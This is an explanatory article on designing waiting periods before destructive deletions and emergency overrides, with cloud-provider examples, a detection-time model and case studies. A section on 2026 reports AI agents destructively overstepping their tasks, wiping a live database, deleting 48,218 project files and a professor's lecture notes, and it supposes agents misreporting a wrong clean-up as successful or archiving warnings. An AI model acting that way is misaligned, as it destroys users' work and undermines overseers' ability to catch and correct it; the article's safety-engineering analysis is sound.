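# How long to delay destructive operations, and how to design emergency overrides

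## What a waiting period before deletion does

A waiting period before deletion is a set interval between a request to destroy something in a computer system and its destruction. During the interval, the data, encryption key, account or service is out of use but intact, and someone with the right permission can cancel the deletion. Cloud providers, email services and software companies use waiting periods for destructive operations, meaning actions after which nobody can restore the thing by ordinary means. The interval gives people time to notice and undo a mistaken or malicious request, whether it came from a person, a script or an AI agent (a language model that issues commands on someone's behalf).

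### One key, from request to purge

AWS Key Management Service (AWS KMS) creates encryption keys for Amazon's cloud customers and encrypts and decrypts data with them. To delete a key, an administrator submits a request with a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30. The key's state changes to "pending deletion" almost at once. The key still exists, but nobody can encrypt or decrypt anything with it. AWS writes an entry in the customer's activity log at this point and another when it deletes the key.

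Someone can cancel a key's pending deletion with a single command. According to AWS's *Cancel key deletion*, the key then becomes disabled, and someone has to enable it before any application can use it again. In AWS's table of key states, trying to enable a key that is still pending deletion fails. Keeping the key and putting it back into service are therefore separate decisions, and cancelling the deletion does not by itself end an outage. According to Google Cloud's *Key version states*, a restored key also comes back disabled on Google's platform.

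If nobody cancels, AWS deletes the key, its aliases (the readable names by which applications refer to it) and all its metadata. This irreversible step is the purge, and it can come up to 24 hours later than scheduled. If the key has replicas in other regions, the rules in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* start the primary key's waiting period only once the last replica is gone, which could take indefinitely long.

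AWS advises anyone who is unsure about deleting a key to disable it instead. A disabled key can't be used until someone re-enables it. A key pending deletion is also unusable, but AWS deletes it on a set date.

### Why losing the key loses the data

The wait matters so much for keys because of the way cloud services encrypt. They rarely encrypt a customer's files directly with the customer's main key. They use what AWS calls envelope encryption, which has two layers. The service first encrypts the message with a data key, and then encrypts the data key with the long-term key *k*:

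ciphertext = Encrypt(data key, message)

encrypted data key = Encrypt(*k*, data key)

The service can safely store the encrypted message and the encrypted data key together, since neither is readable without *k*. To read the message, the service uses *k* to decrypt the data key, then uses the data key to decrypt the message. Destroying *k* makes every data key it encrypted unrecoverable, so nobody can read the files even though they are still intact on disk. Extra copies of the encrypted files do not help, because they depend on the same key.

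There is also no spare copy of *k*, because AWS generates its keys inside dedicated hardware and gives no one, including its own staff, a way to view or export them in readable form. Customers can instead import a key they made elsewhere and keep a copy, but for ordinary symmetric keys (where one key both encrypts and decrypts), that copy cannot recover the data after a purge. AWS binds metadata unique to each KMS key into every ciphertext, so a new KMS key with identical material cannot decrypt the old data. Administrators also cannot look up in advance how much data they would lose, because AWS KMS does not count the ciphertexts that depend on a key.

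The damage can stay hidden for a while. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes an encrypted disk attached to a running server. The server used the KMS key once, when it attached the disk, to decrypt the disk's data key, which the hardware then kept. If the KMS key becomes unusable, the server can still read and write to the disk, but if someone detaches the disk, it can't be attached again until the KMS key works. Someone can cancel the deletion and re-enable the key while the deletion is pending, but not after the key is purged.

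Some organisations destroy encryption keys deliberately to make the data permanently unreadable, a practice called crypto-shredding. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* applies the term to any data whose key is gone, whether or not the loss was intentional.

### Soft deletion, and the ways to change a pending deletion

Outside encryption, a waiting period usually takes the form of soft deletion, in which the system marks data as deleted and hides it from users but keeps it restorable. Google Cloud describes soft deletion as a stage that leaves time to recover data marked for deletion by accident or error. Its file storage turns soft deletion on by default for seven days, during which nobody can permanently delete the file, according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*. In Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for keys, passwords and certificates, one operation soft-deletes an item,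 and permanently deleting it before the period ends takes a second operation that requires a special right.

*Cancelling* a pending deletion stops it and keeps the data. *Shortening* the wait brings the purge forward but leaves some waiting period in place. AWS has no command for shortening the wait and rejects a second deletion request for a key that is already pending deletion, but an administrator can cancel the deletion and schedule it again with a shorter wait. For example, an administrator who does this ten days into a 30-day wait and chooses seven days moves the purge from day 30 to day 17. Google Cloud customers set the length of the wait when they create a key and cannot change it afterwards.

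*Waiving* the wait means purging at once. Gmail keeps deleted messages in the bin for 30 days, but a user can open the bin and press "Delete forever", according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Azure Key Vault lets anyone with the purge right waive the wait, unless the customer has turned on purge protection, in which case nobody can purge before the period ends. AWS KMS does not let anyone waive the wait.

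An *emergency override* is an exceptional, recorded way to shorten or waive a wait. Engineers also call it "break-glass", after the glass that people break to set off a fire alarm. Gmail's "Delete forever" button is not an emergency override, because any user can press it at any time, for any reason. The permissions for all four actions differ between services and are important enough to cover separately.

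### How a wait differs from a confirmation and from a backup

A waiting period starts after the system accepts a deletion request, while a confirmation prompt comes before. Many services use both. AWS's *Schedule key deletion* describes a web console procedure in which the administrator reads a warning, checks a column showing when each key was last used, enters the number of days to wait and ticks a box. Google Cloud's console requires the administrator to type the key's name. Huawei Cloud's *Deleting One or More CMKs* (a CMK is a customer's master key) describes a tick box combined with a wait of at least seven days. On the AWS command line, the documented command takes the key's identifier and the number of days and has no confirmation step, but the waiting period still applies.

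A confirmation prompt is a weak safeguard because the person answering it has just asked for the deletion and usually believes the request is right. Atlassian (2022), which makes Jira and Confluence, describes such a case. One team wanted to remove an obsolete app from customers' sites but gave another team the identifiers of the whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion interface accepted either kind. Colleagues had reviewed the script, but they checked which interface it called and how, not what the identifiers referred to. The script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes. Atlassian counts the lack of any warning about the type of deletion among the causes. A prompt reading "883 entire sites" might well have stopped the deletion, though a bare "are you sure?" probably would not have.

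Prompts do even less when no person is at the keyboard, because a script can supply the confirmation as easily as the command. Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases, used to hold storage volumes for 48 hours if a customer deleted them through its web dashboard, but destroyed them immediately if the request came through its API. It extended the 48-hour hold to API requests after an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, one of its customers. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that a person hesitates before a bad command, while an agent goes on to its next tool call. A waiting period can help even when the requester doesn't hesitate, but only if somebody else notices the deletion before the period ends.

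A waiting period keeps the original data in place, so recovery can take less work than restoring from a backup, which is a separate copy made earlier. Atlassian had good backups during its 2022 outage, and no customer lost more than five minutes of data, but some customers were without their sites for up to 14 days. The first restoration method took about 70 steps. It created a new site with new identifiers for each deleted one, but many other systems still had the old identifiers in their records. If the sites had only been pending deletion, most of that work would have been unnecessary. Atlassian's first commitment after the outage was to introduce soft deletion across all its systems.

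Backups cover losses that a waiting period cannot, such as hardware failure, corrupted data, or a mistaken deletion that is discovered only after the purge. But they cannot always restore deleted data. Atlassian makes daily database backups and keeps them for 30 days, but it warns in *Track storage and move data across apps* that it cannot use them to restore deleted projects or sites, because the data is spread across many small services. It recommends that customers make their own backups. Customers cannot copy a key that AWS generated, so the waiting period is their only protection against losing it through a mistaken deletion.

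### How long real services wait

| Service and what it deletes | Minimum | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, storage volumes | not published | 48 hours | not published |
| Atlassian, cloud sites and products | not published | 14 days | not published |
| Google, messages in Gmail's bin | none (user can waive) | 30 days | 30 days |
| AWS, encryption keys | 7 days | 30 days | 30 days |
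| Google Cloud, encryption keys | 24 hours (0 for import-only keys) | 30 days | 120 days |
| Microsoft, Azure Key Vault items | 7 days (less with the purge right) | 90 days | 90 days |
| Huawei Cloud, encryption keys | 7 days | not published | 1,096 days |

Atlassian announced its 14-day waiting period in 2022 as a follow-up to the outage. In July 2026, customers still had 14 days to restore a deleted product, according to Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, unless they had used a separate process for immediate deletion. Customers who let a paid subscription lapse instead get 15 more days of access and then 60 days to reactivate.

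For recovery purposes, a waiting period ends when the people who need the data can no longer retrieve it. This can be later than the last day of the published period. According to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*, administrators of organisations' Gmail accounts can restore mail for a further 25 days after its "permanent" deletion, so a message that spent its full term in the bin is recoverable for 55 days in all. By contrast, traces of a destroyed Google Cloud key can remain in Google's systems for up to 45 days, but the customer cannot recover the key during that time.

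Railway's two days and Huawei Cloud's three years serve much the same purpose but differ by a factor of more than 500. Even for encryption keys, where deletion causes the same kind of loss at every provider, a customer can choose 24 hours at one provider and 1,096 days at another. Some of this spread may reflect real differences between customers, but the providers' guidance does little to help a customer choose a number. Google Cloud recommends its default of 30 days unless an application or a regulation requires otherwise. Microsoft goes a little further and explains that 90 days should give users enough time to notice an accidental deletion and respond. That is the right goal, but the explanation leaves open how long people take to notice.

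Each extra day of waiting gives people more time to catch a mistaken deletion, but it also holds up every correct one. The delay applies to all deletions because the system cannot distinguish the mistaken ones at the moment of the request. The name of a deleted Azure vault stays blocked for the whole period unless someone purges the vault first. In Atlassian's public tracker, *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites* records the complaint that a site which a customer has cancelled and deleted is only suspended, or even still fully accessible, when the customer wanted it gone immediately.

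## Deriving the length from how long mistakes take to notice and stop

A waiting period saves data only if someone notices the mistaken deletion and cancels it before the purge. Two intervals therefore decide how long it should be. *Detection time* (D) runs from the deletion request until someone notices it. *Response time* (R) runs from then until someone has cancelled the deletion. With a waiting period of length W, people can undo a mistake in time if

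D + R < W

Both intervals vary from one mistake to the next, and a few mistakes go unnoticed for years, so no practical wait covers all of them. The designer has to choose a share of mistakes to save, say 95%, and then find the shortest W for which

P(D + R < W) ≥ 0.95

*Self-Securing Storage* (Strunk, Goodson and colleagues, 2000) described a storage server that kept every old version of every file for a guaranteed time, whatever commands it received from connected computers. The paper called this time the detection window and advised administrators to weigh a longer window against the disk space it would use. It estimated that with 10 gigabytes reserved for old versions, a server that wrote 143 megabytes a day could keep more than 70 days of history, while one that wrote a gigabyte a day could keep 10 days. These estimates show how long a wait the disk space allows, but the wait people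 need depends on how quickly they notice and react.

### What counts as response time

After someone notices a symptom, such as an error message or a missing file, the first step in responding is to work out that a deletion caused it. This can be slow when the symptom seems to have another cause. For example, if a server cannot attach an encrypted disk, its operators may suspect the disk before they think of a key that a colleague scheduled for deletion three weeks ago.

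The person who diagnoses the mistake often lacks permission to cancel the operation and has to find someone who has it, who may be in another team or time zone, or on holiday. The last step is to cancel the operation. Cancelling the deletion of one AWS key takes a single command, but for hundreds of thousands of files it may take a script and a list of which files to keep.

Response time does not include repair, because only the cancellation has to happen before the purge. Once the deletion is cancelled, the data is safe, and engineers can spend days re-enabling keys, reconnecting applications and checking for damage. An organisation that needs two hours to cancel and two weeks to repair should use two hours as its response time when calculating the delay.

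It makes sense to cancel a deletion on suspicion and finish the diagnosis afterwards. If the cancellation was a mistake, someone can request the deletion again, whereas failing to cancel a mistaken deletion can destroy the data. If nobody yet knows which files are affected, the quickest response is to pause all purges and sort the wanted files from the unwanted ones later.

### Why the average is the wrong number

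Suppose an organisation reviews ten mistaken deletions and finds that it needed 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 20 and 60 days to notice each one and be ready to cancel it. (The numbers are invented.) A wait equal to the average, 10 days, would have left time to cancel eight of the ten. A wait equal to the median, 2.5 days, would have left time to cancel only five. Cancelling nine would have required a wait of more than 20 days, and cancelling all ten would have required more than 60. Most mistakes are noticed quickly and could be cancelled under almost any wait, so the slow ones determine how long the wait should be.

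That is why the rule uses a high percentile of D + R. Ideally the organisation measures the total for each incident. If it has only separate records of detection and response, it can still get a safe figure by adding a high percentile of each. Suppose detection takes more than 40 days in 2.5% of mistakes, and response takes more than 3 days in 2.5%. At most 5% of mistakes can exceed either limit, so a 44-day wait covers at least 95% of them, even if slow detection and slow response tend to occur together. Adding two 95th percentiles would guarantee coverage of only 90%.

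Estimating a high percentile takes more incidents than most organisations are likely to have. To be 95% confident that a wait covers at least 95% of mistakes, an organisation would need records of 59 past mistakes, all noticed and stopped within that time. If the wait covered exactly 95% of mistakes, the chance of all 59 being stopped in time would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The estimate also holds only if future mistakes resemble past ones.

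Cancellation logs can also understate how long people take to notice mistakes. If a service waits 30 days before purging data, every cancellation it records will fall within those 30 days, so operators who look only at cancellations will think the wait is long enough. They also need to count mistakes discovered after the purge, which they can find in support requests for missing data and in restores from backup. The count will still omit mistakes that nobody ever noticed.

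### What Google observed

Large operators have better records of how long mistakes go unnoticed. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*, gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common choices for the delay between soft deletion and purge. Google found that most account hijackings and data integrity problems were discovered within 60 days, and concluded that the case for a longer delay "may not be strong".

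The 60-day figure is useful but imprecise. A majority could be 55% or 95%, and at 55%, a 60-day delay would end before nearly half the cases were noticed. The figure also covers only detection, so time to respond must be added. It comes from services with millions of users who may notice damage and complain, while a company with 50 employees has far fewer people who might notice a missing file.

Google also studied 19 of its own data recoveries. The most common losses that users could see came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. In the hardest cases, low-level corruption or deletion surfaced weeks to months after the faulty software went live. The sample is small, and the chapter gives no breakdown of detection times. But a delay based on a high percentile of detection times has to cover the hardest cases, and "months" could easily mean more than 60 days.

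A wait shorter than the time it takes to stop a slow bug can still save some of the data, because each item's waiting period starts when the bug deletes that item. Google gives the example of a fault that deletes 10 rows of a database every minute for weeks, which is 14,400 rows a day. If someone notices and cancels after 45 days, the fault has deleted 648,000 rows. A 30-day wait saves the 432,000 deleted in the last 30 days and loses the other third. At a steady rate, the share saved is the wait, W, divided by the number of days from the first deletion to the cancellation. If a faulty script instead deletes everything in one night, a wait that is a day too short saves nothing.

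These observations are at least ten years old, and newer large datasets on slow detection cover break-ins rather than mistaken deletions. But Google's chapter includes one incident with enough dates to test specific waiting periods.

### Google Music, 2012

Google Music let people buy songs and upload their own. When users deleted tracks, an automated pipeline removed the data in stages. Engineers rebuilt this pipeline to cope with the service's growth, and the new version first ran on 6 February 2012. It removed metadata, the records that describe each track and point to its audio. Nothing looked wrong, so the team let a second stage remove the audio as well.

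On 6 March a user reported that the service was skipping tracks that used to play. Staff first looked for a streaming problem. The next day an engineer found that a track had lost the reference to its audio, and traced the loss to the deletion pipeline. The team switched the pipeline off and ran a program to measure the damage. On 8 March they found that the pipeline had wrongly removed about 600,000 audio references, affecting 21,000 users. The cause was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of several processes finishes first.

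A bin from which users could restore their own tracks would not have helped, because the affected users had not deleted anything. The waiting period would have had to start when the pipeline selected data for deletion. The table shows how three of the common waiting periods would have worked for data that the pipeline removed on its first run. Day 29 was 6 March because 2012 was a leap year.

| Waiting period | Purge date | User complains, 6 March | Engineer finds cause, 7 March | Team sizes damage, 8 March |
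|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 21 February | 14 days too late | 15 days too late | 16 days too late |
| 30 days | 7 March | 1 day in time | same day as purge | 1 day too late |
| 45 days | 22 March | 16 days in time | 15 days in time | 14 days in time |

A 15-day delay would have failed. With 30 days, the outcome would have depended on the hour of the purge and on how purges could be cancelled. If the engineer could have paused all purges as soon as he suspected the pipeline, he might have saved the data with hours to spare. If he had needed a list of the affected tracks before he could cancel, the list would have come a day late. A 45-day delay would have left a margin of two weeks even if he had needed the list.

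These dates are the worst case for the audio, which was deleted in the second stage. Google does not give the date of that stage, and each day between the two stages would have added a day to the margin. If the audio had been deleted on 13 February, a 30-day wait would have lasted until 14 March, well after the team had measured the damage. A 15-day wait would have reached 8 March only if the audio had not been deleted until 22 February. The audio mattered most because engineers could have restored the missing references if the audio had been intact.

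The 45-day result was also partly luck, because detection depended on one user's complaint. If that complaint had arrived two weeks later and the investigation had gone at the same pace, the engineer would have found the cause on 21 March and the team would have determined the extent of the damage on 22 March, the day of the purge.

Google repaired much of the damage after the deadline for cancelling had passed. It had 436,223 of the tracks backed up on tape in offsite storage. Trucks brought in more than 5,000 tapes, and users had those tracks back on 13 March. The other tracks, about 161,000, had no tape copy because the pipeline had deleted them before the backup system reached them. Most were shop-bought or promotional tracks that Google could replace from its own store. For the rest, it had users' apps upload the files again, which took more than a week longer. A long enough waiting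 period would also have protected the tracks that had no backups.

### Things that people rarely use

Google Music had listeners every day, but many keys, archives and accounts are used so rarely that nobody notices they are missing until the quarterly report or the annual audit. If a running server has already unlocked its disk, the loss of the disk's key may go unnoticed until the next restart.

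A simple model shows how badly a short wait can perform here. Suppose people use something once every C days, that only this use would expose its deletion, and that a mistaken deletion is equally likely at any point in the cycle. Detection time is then spread evenly between zero and C, and the share of mistakes that a wait catches is

(W − R) / C

With a response time of two days, a 30-day wait catches about 31% of mistaken deletions of something people use once a quarter, and 8% for something they use once a year. To catch 95%, the wait would have to be 89 days for quarterly use and 349 days for annual use. Azure Key Vault's default of 90 days is just long enough for quarterly use. AWS's maximum of 30 days is too short for either, and Google Cloud's maximum of 120 days would catch only about a third of mistakes with a key used once a year. Of the key services compared earlier, only Huawei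 Cloud's lets customers wait a full year.

The model may underestimate how long people take to notice a mistaken deletion. These mistakes often happen when an administrator is clearing out things that nobody seems to be using. A key that the finance team uses only in April looks unused in June, and if the administrator deletes it then, nobody will need it for another ten months.

Waiting a year before every deletion would be excessive for most systems. It is better to give rarely used things a longer wait, or to disable them for one full cycle of use before requesting deletion. Alerts can also help the owner discover a mistake before the next use.

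### Weekends and holidays

The number of working hours in a wait of a few days depends on when it starts. If someone deletes a Railway volume at 18:00 on a Friday, its 48-hour wait ends at 18:00 on Sunday and includes no working hours for a team that works from 09:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. If the wait starts at 10:00 on a Tuesday, it includes 16 working hours.

In the Friday case, the team returns 63 hours after the deletion and 15 hours after the purge. A 72-hour wait would end at 18:00 on Monday and give them one working day, unless Monday was a public holiday. After a four-day weekend that starts on Thursday evening, they return after 111 hours. A seven-day wait normally leaves five working days, though it can leave only two or three around Christmas.

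The weekend matters less for a busy production database than for internal data that only office staff use, because the database's customers will complain on a Saturday and its operator may have someone on call. Weekend deletions may not be rare, because engineers often schedule maintenance scripts for quiet hours, AI agents can work at any time, and an intruder can strike when the fewest people are watching.

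A designer can deal with this by counting the delay in working days, or by keeping the 48 hours but postponing any purge until the team has had at least one full working day. The person who can cancel a purge also needs a deputy. If the only administrator with that permission takes a three-week holiday, a two-week delay can expire even though a colleague noticed the mistake on the first day.

### Intruders

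Someone who breaks into a system may delete data deliberately and try to keep the owner from noticing. Google found that account hijackers commonly delete the original user's data before using the account for spam. Security firms publish figures on *dwell time*, the time between a break-in and its discovery, which give some idea of how long such an intruder has to act.

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives the median dwell time, or how long attackers went undetected, for break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated for clients in 2025. It was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Fewer cases were discovered within a week, and more took between a week and six months. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who obtain IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average.

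An intruder who requested a deletion on the first day would therefore remain undetected through a seven-day wait in more than half of Mandiant's cases, unless the deletion itself gave them away. Seven days is the minimum wait at several key services. In half of the espionage cases, the intruder would remain undetected even through Google Cloud's 120-day maximum.

But dwell time starts with the break-in, while detection time starts with the deletion, which can come much later. An intruder who wants to stay hidden for a year has good reason not to delete anything that people would miss. Ransomware groups, who block access to a victim's data and demand money, do destroy things, but they need the victim to know, and in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases the attackers told the victim themselves. The 393-day figure is therefore a poor guide to how long destructive attacks go unnoticed, and it would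 be a mistake to base every waiting period on it. The worrying case is an intruder who quietly schedules the deletion of backups or keys and announces the attack only after the purge. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that ransomware groups now delete backups from cloud storage.

Intruders can lengthen response time too. Mandiant has seen attackers lock defenders out of emergency accounts, so the people with authority to cancel a deletion cannot log in. An organisation that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days may have no record of who requested an older deletion. If the waiting period is longer than that, investigators can still save the data but have less evidence that the deletion should be cancelled.

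SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives much longer times from IBM's annual study, in which organisations took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. The study covered 602 organisations with incidents between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston Privacy, 2026). Part of the gap between 183 days and Mandiant's 14 probably comes from comparing a mean with a median, since a few very long cases pull up a mean. The two organisations also studied different groups of victims. IBM's 64 days should not be included in the sum as response time, because containing a breach means ending the intruder's access. Cancelling a pending deletion can take minutes, provided the intruder can't request it again.

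If a system discards its oldest deleted data whenever disk space runs out, an intruder can cut the waiting period short by filling the disk with junk. Strunk and colleagues foresaw this in 2000 and proposed slowing down the machine writing the junk until a person could step in.

### How quickly people noticed deletions by AI agents in 2026

News reports from 2026 allow a rough comparison with agents. In July, a developer gave Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal web project. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent ran a database tool with the live database set as its scratch copy. The tool empties the scratch copy before rebuilding it, so it wiped all 22 tables.

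According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote on Reddit in September that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the loss to a clean-up script, written by the agent, that mishandled symbolic links (entries that point to files or folders elsewhere). The script also damaged the project's local version history, which could have helped to undo the deletion.

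The largest loss of work came in October, when an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish television competition, weeks before its release. The broadcaster, TV4, attributes the loss to "the human factor" and not to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of his lecture notes and his current syllabus (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*). According to Baude's post, this happened while he was at lunch (quoted in Карпенко, 2026, *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*). Baude came back to a message from Claude admitting the mistake (Говорит Москва, *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые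 лекции профессора из Чикаго*).

| Month (2026) | What the agent deleted | Time from deletion to notice | How it came to light | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 22 tables of a live database | minutes | agent reported it | mostly, from backups and other sources |
| September | 48,218 project files | not published | agent admitted it | not published |
| October | finished edit of a television season | not published | not published | backup failed; raw footage survived |
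| November | a year of lecture notes and a syllabus | a lunch break at most | agent's message | yes, through Dropbox |

A 24-hour wait before deletion would have been ample in both cases with a known time, but that doesn't justify so short a wait for agents in general. In three of the four cases, the agent itself told the user what it had done. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the same happened in August, when Claude Opus 5 deleted a developer's profile directory and replied "Sorry, typo". An agent can only report a mistake it recognises, and an agent that has confused this year's files with last year's may report a successful clean-up. Someone also has to read the message, which may not happen until Monday if the agent works through a weekend.

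Four cases are a very small sample. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 incidents in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. A larger collection of reported incidents would have much the same bias, because most reports describe visible losses. Owners can't overlook an empty database, such as PocketOS's production database, or a missing television season, and they can report the loss the same day. Such reports therefore understate how long detection can take. If an agent wrongly emptied a folder of old invoices in September 2026, and nobody opens that folder until the accounts are due the following spring, the deletion cannot yet appear in any report.

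## Making mistakes visible during the wait

Under the rule D + R < W, an organisation can save more data from mistaken deletion by lengthening the wait or by detecting mistakes faster. Cutting detection time by a day helps as much as adding a day to the wait, without delaying correct deletions. Faster detection can also save data that could otherwise be saved only by an intolerably long wait.

*DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Facebook uses to delete users' data. The system keeps logs from which engineers can restore anything deleted in the previous 90 days, so it works much like a 90-day waiting period. The paper reports how long staff took to discover four large mistakes, all caused by faulty code. One took 100 days to discover, and engineers had to restore the data from ordinary backups, which Facebook also kept for 90 days.

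| What the code wrongly deleted | What revealed it | Time until discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 100 million records of users' devices | product alerts | same day | recovery took 12 hours |
| about 17,000 Instagram photos | user reports | within 10 days | recovery took about 10 days |
| hundreds of millions of videos | user reports | 100 days | recovery took 70 days, with some loss |
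| videos (number not published) | user reports | 2 years | significant loss |

Facebook would have had to keep deleted data for more than two years to save everything by waiting. If an alert had exposed the video bugs on the first day, a week or two could have been enough.

### Switching the thing off at once

People tend to notice a deletion when something stops working. AWS makes a key unusable as soon as someone schedules its deletion. The design Atlassian adopted after its 2022 outage suspends a deleted site for 14 days. Users can't open the site, and administrators see a status notice in their console and can ask for it back.

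If the site instead kept working until the purge, its users would see no fault before then, so detection through use would take at least as long as the wait (D ≥ W), however long the wait was. A 90-day wait would only postpone the loss by 90 days, unless a notice or a separate check revealed the mistake.

A provider can also disable a resource partway through the wait, but people who notice only when they try to use it then have only the remaining time to respond. For internet domain names, ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires registrars, the companies that sell domains, to cut off an expired domain for at least the last eight days in which its owner can still renew it, with some exceptions. In ICANN's example, a domain that expires on 1 October and is deleted by the registrar on 20 October must be off from 12 October. Most registries must then give the owner another 30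 days to recover the domain, which stays off throughout. According to ICANNWiki's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy*, the interruption is meant to alert owners who did not receive the reminders or did not act on them.

Switching a system off as soon as someone requests its deletion turns a mistaken request into an immediate outage, and for a payment system even an hour can be expensive. But cancelling the deletion ends that outage. If the system stays on until the purge, the outage starts then, when cancelling is no longer possible. Switching off early also lets the requester choose when any outage happens. If they make the request on a Tuesday morning, failures occur while the people who can fix them are at work. If the deletion is correct and nobody needs the system any more, switching it off causes no outage.

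### When nothing fails

Disabling a key does not always stop the systems that depend on it. For example, an AWS server that has already attached an encrypted disk can keep using it because the server's hardware still holds the data key. AWS warns that a production disk can run like this for months or years, but the longest wait it offers before deleting a key is 30 days. If nobody detaches the disk or restarts the server during the wait, the first failure comes after the key is deleted, when the data can no longer be recovered.

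If someone disables or deletes an encryption key on Microsoft Azure, or the key expires, Azure automatically shuts down every virtual machine (a rented server that runs as software) with a disk that uses it. The machines won't start again until someone enables the key or assigns a new one. This design is harsh, since one wrong click can stop a whole fleet of healthy servers, but it is safer for data that nobody can recreate, because the owners are likely to notice while they can still cancel the deletion.

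AWS customers have to look for the dependency themselves. AWS tells them to verify that no disk or snapshot (a stored copy of a disk) uses the key before deleting it. They could also detach and reattach one disk on the first day of the wait. If the disk doesn't reattach, they can cancel the deletion, re-enable the key and attach the disk again.

Key pairs used for encryption have a similar gap. The public key encrypts and the private key decrypts, and people can download the public key and use it outside AWS. After AWS disables the private key, they can keep encrypting messages with no error or warning from AWS. The problem appears only when someone tries to decrypt a message. AWS advises owners to search their activity log for downloads of the public key before they delete such a pair.

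### Disabling as a separate first step

Google Cloud customers can require that a key be disabled before anyone can schedule its destruction, according to the company's *Control key version destruction*. A disabled key has no purge date, so a team can leave it disabled until they are satisfied that nothing needs it before scheduling its destruction.

Disabling a key first is especially useful where the provider caps the wait. In the earlier model, AWS's 30-day maximum caught about 31% of mistaken deletions of something people use once a quarter. If the team disables the key for 60 days before requesting a 30-day wait, the key is off for 90 days. With the same two-day response time, the share caught rises to about 97%.

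But Google Cloud's rule only requires the key to be disabled and sets no minimum time in that state. A script can disable a key and request its destruction a second later. Google Cloud suggests giving the two permissions to different people, which would stop a single script or administrator from doing both.

Someone also has to watch for failures while the key is disabled. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* recommends searching the activity log for errors from attempts to use a disabled key. These entries can also shorten the response time, because they help identify the application that still needs the key.

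### Checking when someone last used it

The best time to catch a mistake is before the wait begins. In April 2026, AWS began recording when each key was last used (AWS, 2026). When an administrator requests a deletion in the web console, the warning now shows how many of the selected keys were used recently.

Customers can also use the record to block requests automatically. An example policy from AWS rejects any request to delete or disable a key that someone has used in the past 365 days. A warning helps only if the requester reads it, but this policy also stops a script or AI agent that ignores warnings. The drawback is that the team must change the policy before it can disable a recently used key to see what breaks.

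The last-use check misses a disk that is already attached to a running server. If the server attached the disk 14 months ago and nothing has used the key since, the key appears to have been idle for 14 months. The deletion request passes the 365-day rule, and the disk then works normally throughout the wait. Switching off the key and checking its last use both fail here because the attached disk keeps running without using the key again, so combining them adds little protection.

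The record also goes back only to 23 April 2026 in most regions. If a finance team uses a key only for its annual accounts, and last did so in March 2026, the record will still be blank in December. Activity logs would show the March use, but AWS's standard event history covers only 90 days, so the team would need to have stored its logs separately. The record can also miss very recent use, because it can lag by up to an hour.

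Even a complete record would cover only past events. An organisation may go years without using the key to an emergency backup, but will need it when something goes wrong.

### Telling someone other than the requester

A notice to the requester has the same weakness as a confirmation prompt. A notice to the data's owner, the teams that use the data, or the engineers on call is more useful.

*Introducing delayed destruction for Secret Manager* (Viswanathan and Babenko, 2024) describes such a notice for Google's store of passwords, certificates and other credentials. A customer can set a delay, during which the credential is disabled, and can have the system notify on-call staff whenever someone schedules a credential for destruction. Both features were optional at launch, and destruction was still immediate by default.

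AWS customers can build something similar. AWS's *Get Amazon SNS notifications* explains how to email the details whenever a key becomes disabled or pending deletion. In a large organisation, most of these emails will be about correct deletions, so recipients may stop reading them.

An alarm on attempted use is more informative, because it goes off only when a person or application tries to use a key that is pending deletion. Each customer has to set it up, and AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* gives the steps. The alarm email does not identify the key or the attempted operation, so the recipient has to find both in the log, which slows the response. The alarm also does not go off for a disk that runs on a data key in memory, since nothing tries to use the KMS key.

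AWS also publishes an automation that immediately cancels any scheduled key deletion and sends a notice. This removes most of the detection and response time, but it also cancels correct deletions, so an organisation that uses it needs another way to carry those out.

Notices must use a channel that will still work after the deletion. Once a registrar cuts off an expired domain, email to addresses on that domain may stop arriving. ICANN therefore recommends that owners register a second email address that doesn't depend on the domain. Atlassian had the same problem in 2022, when it deleted customers' sites along with the contact details it needed to reach those customers. Atlassian has since made its support form usable without logging in.

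### Notices about deletions by AI agents

Sending a message does not end the detection time. If it goes only to the AI agent that requested the deletion, the message will probably change nothing, because the agent still has the mistaken belief that led to the request. The agent may also finish its task and stop running weeks before the purge.

An email notice helps an agent's operator catch a mistake only if the operator reads and understands it. An operator whose agents schedule 200 deletions a day is unlikely to read 200 emails, and one on holiday may read none. If the agent manages the operator's inbox, it might archive the notice before the operator sees it.

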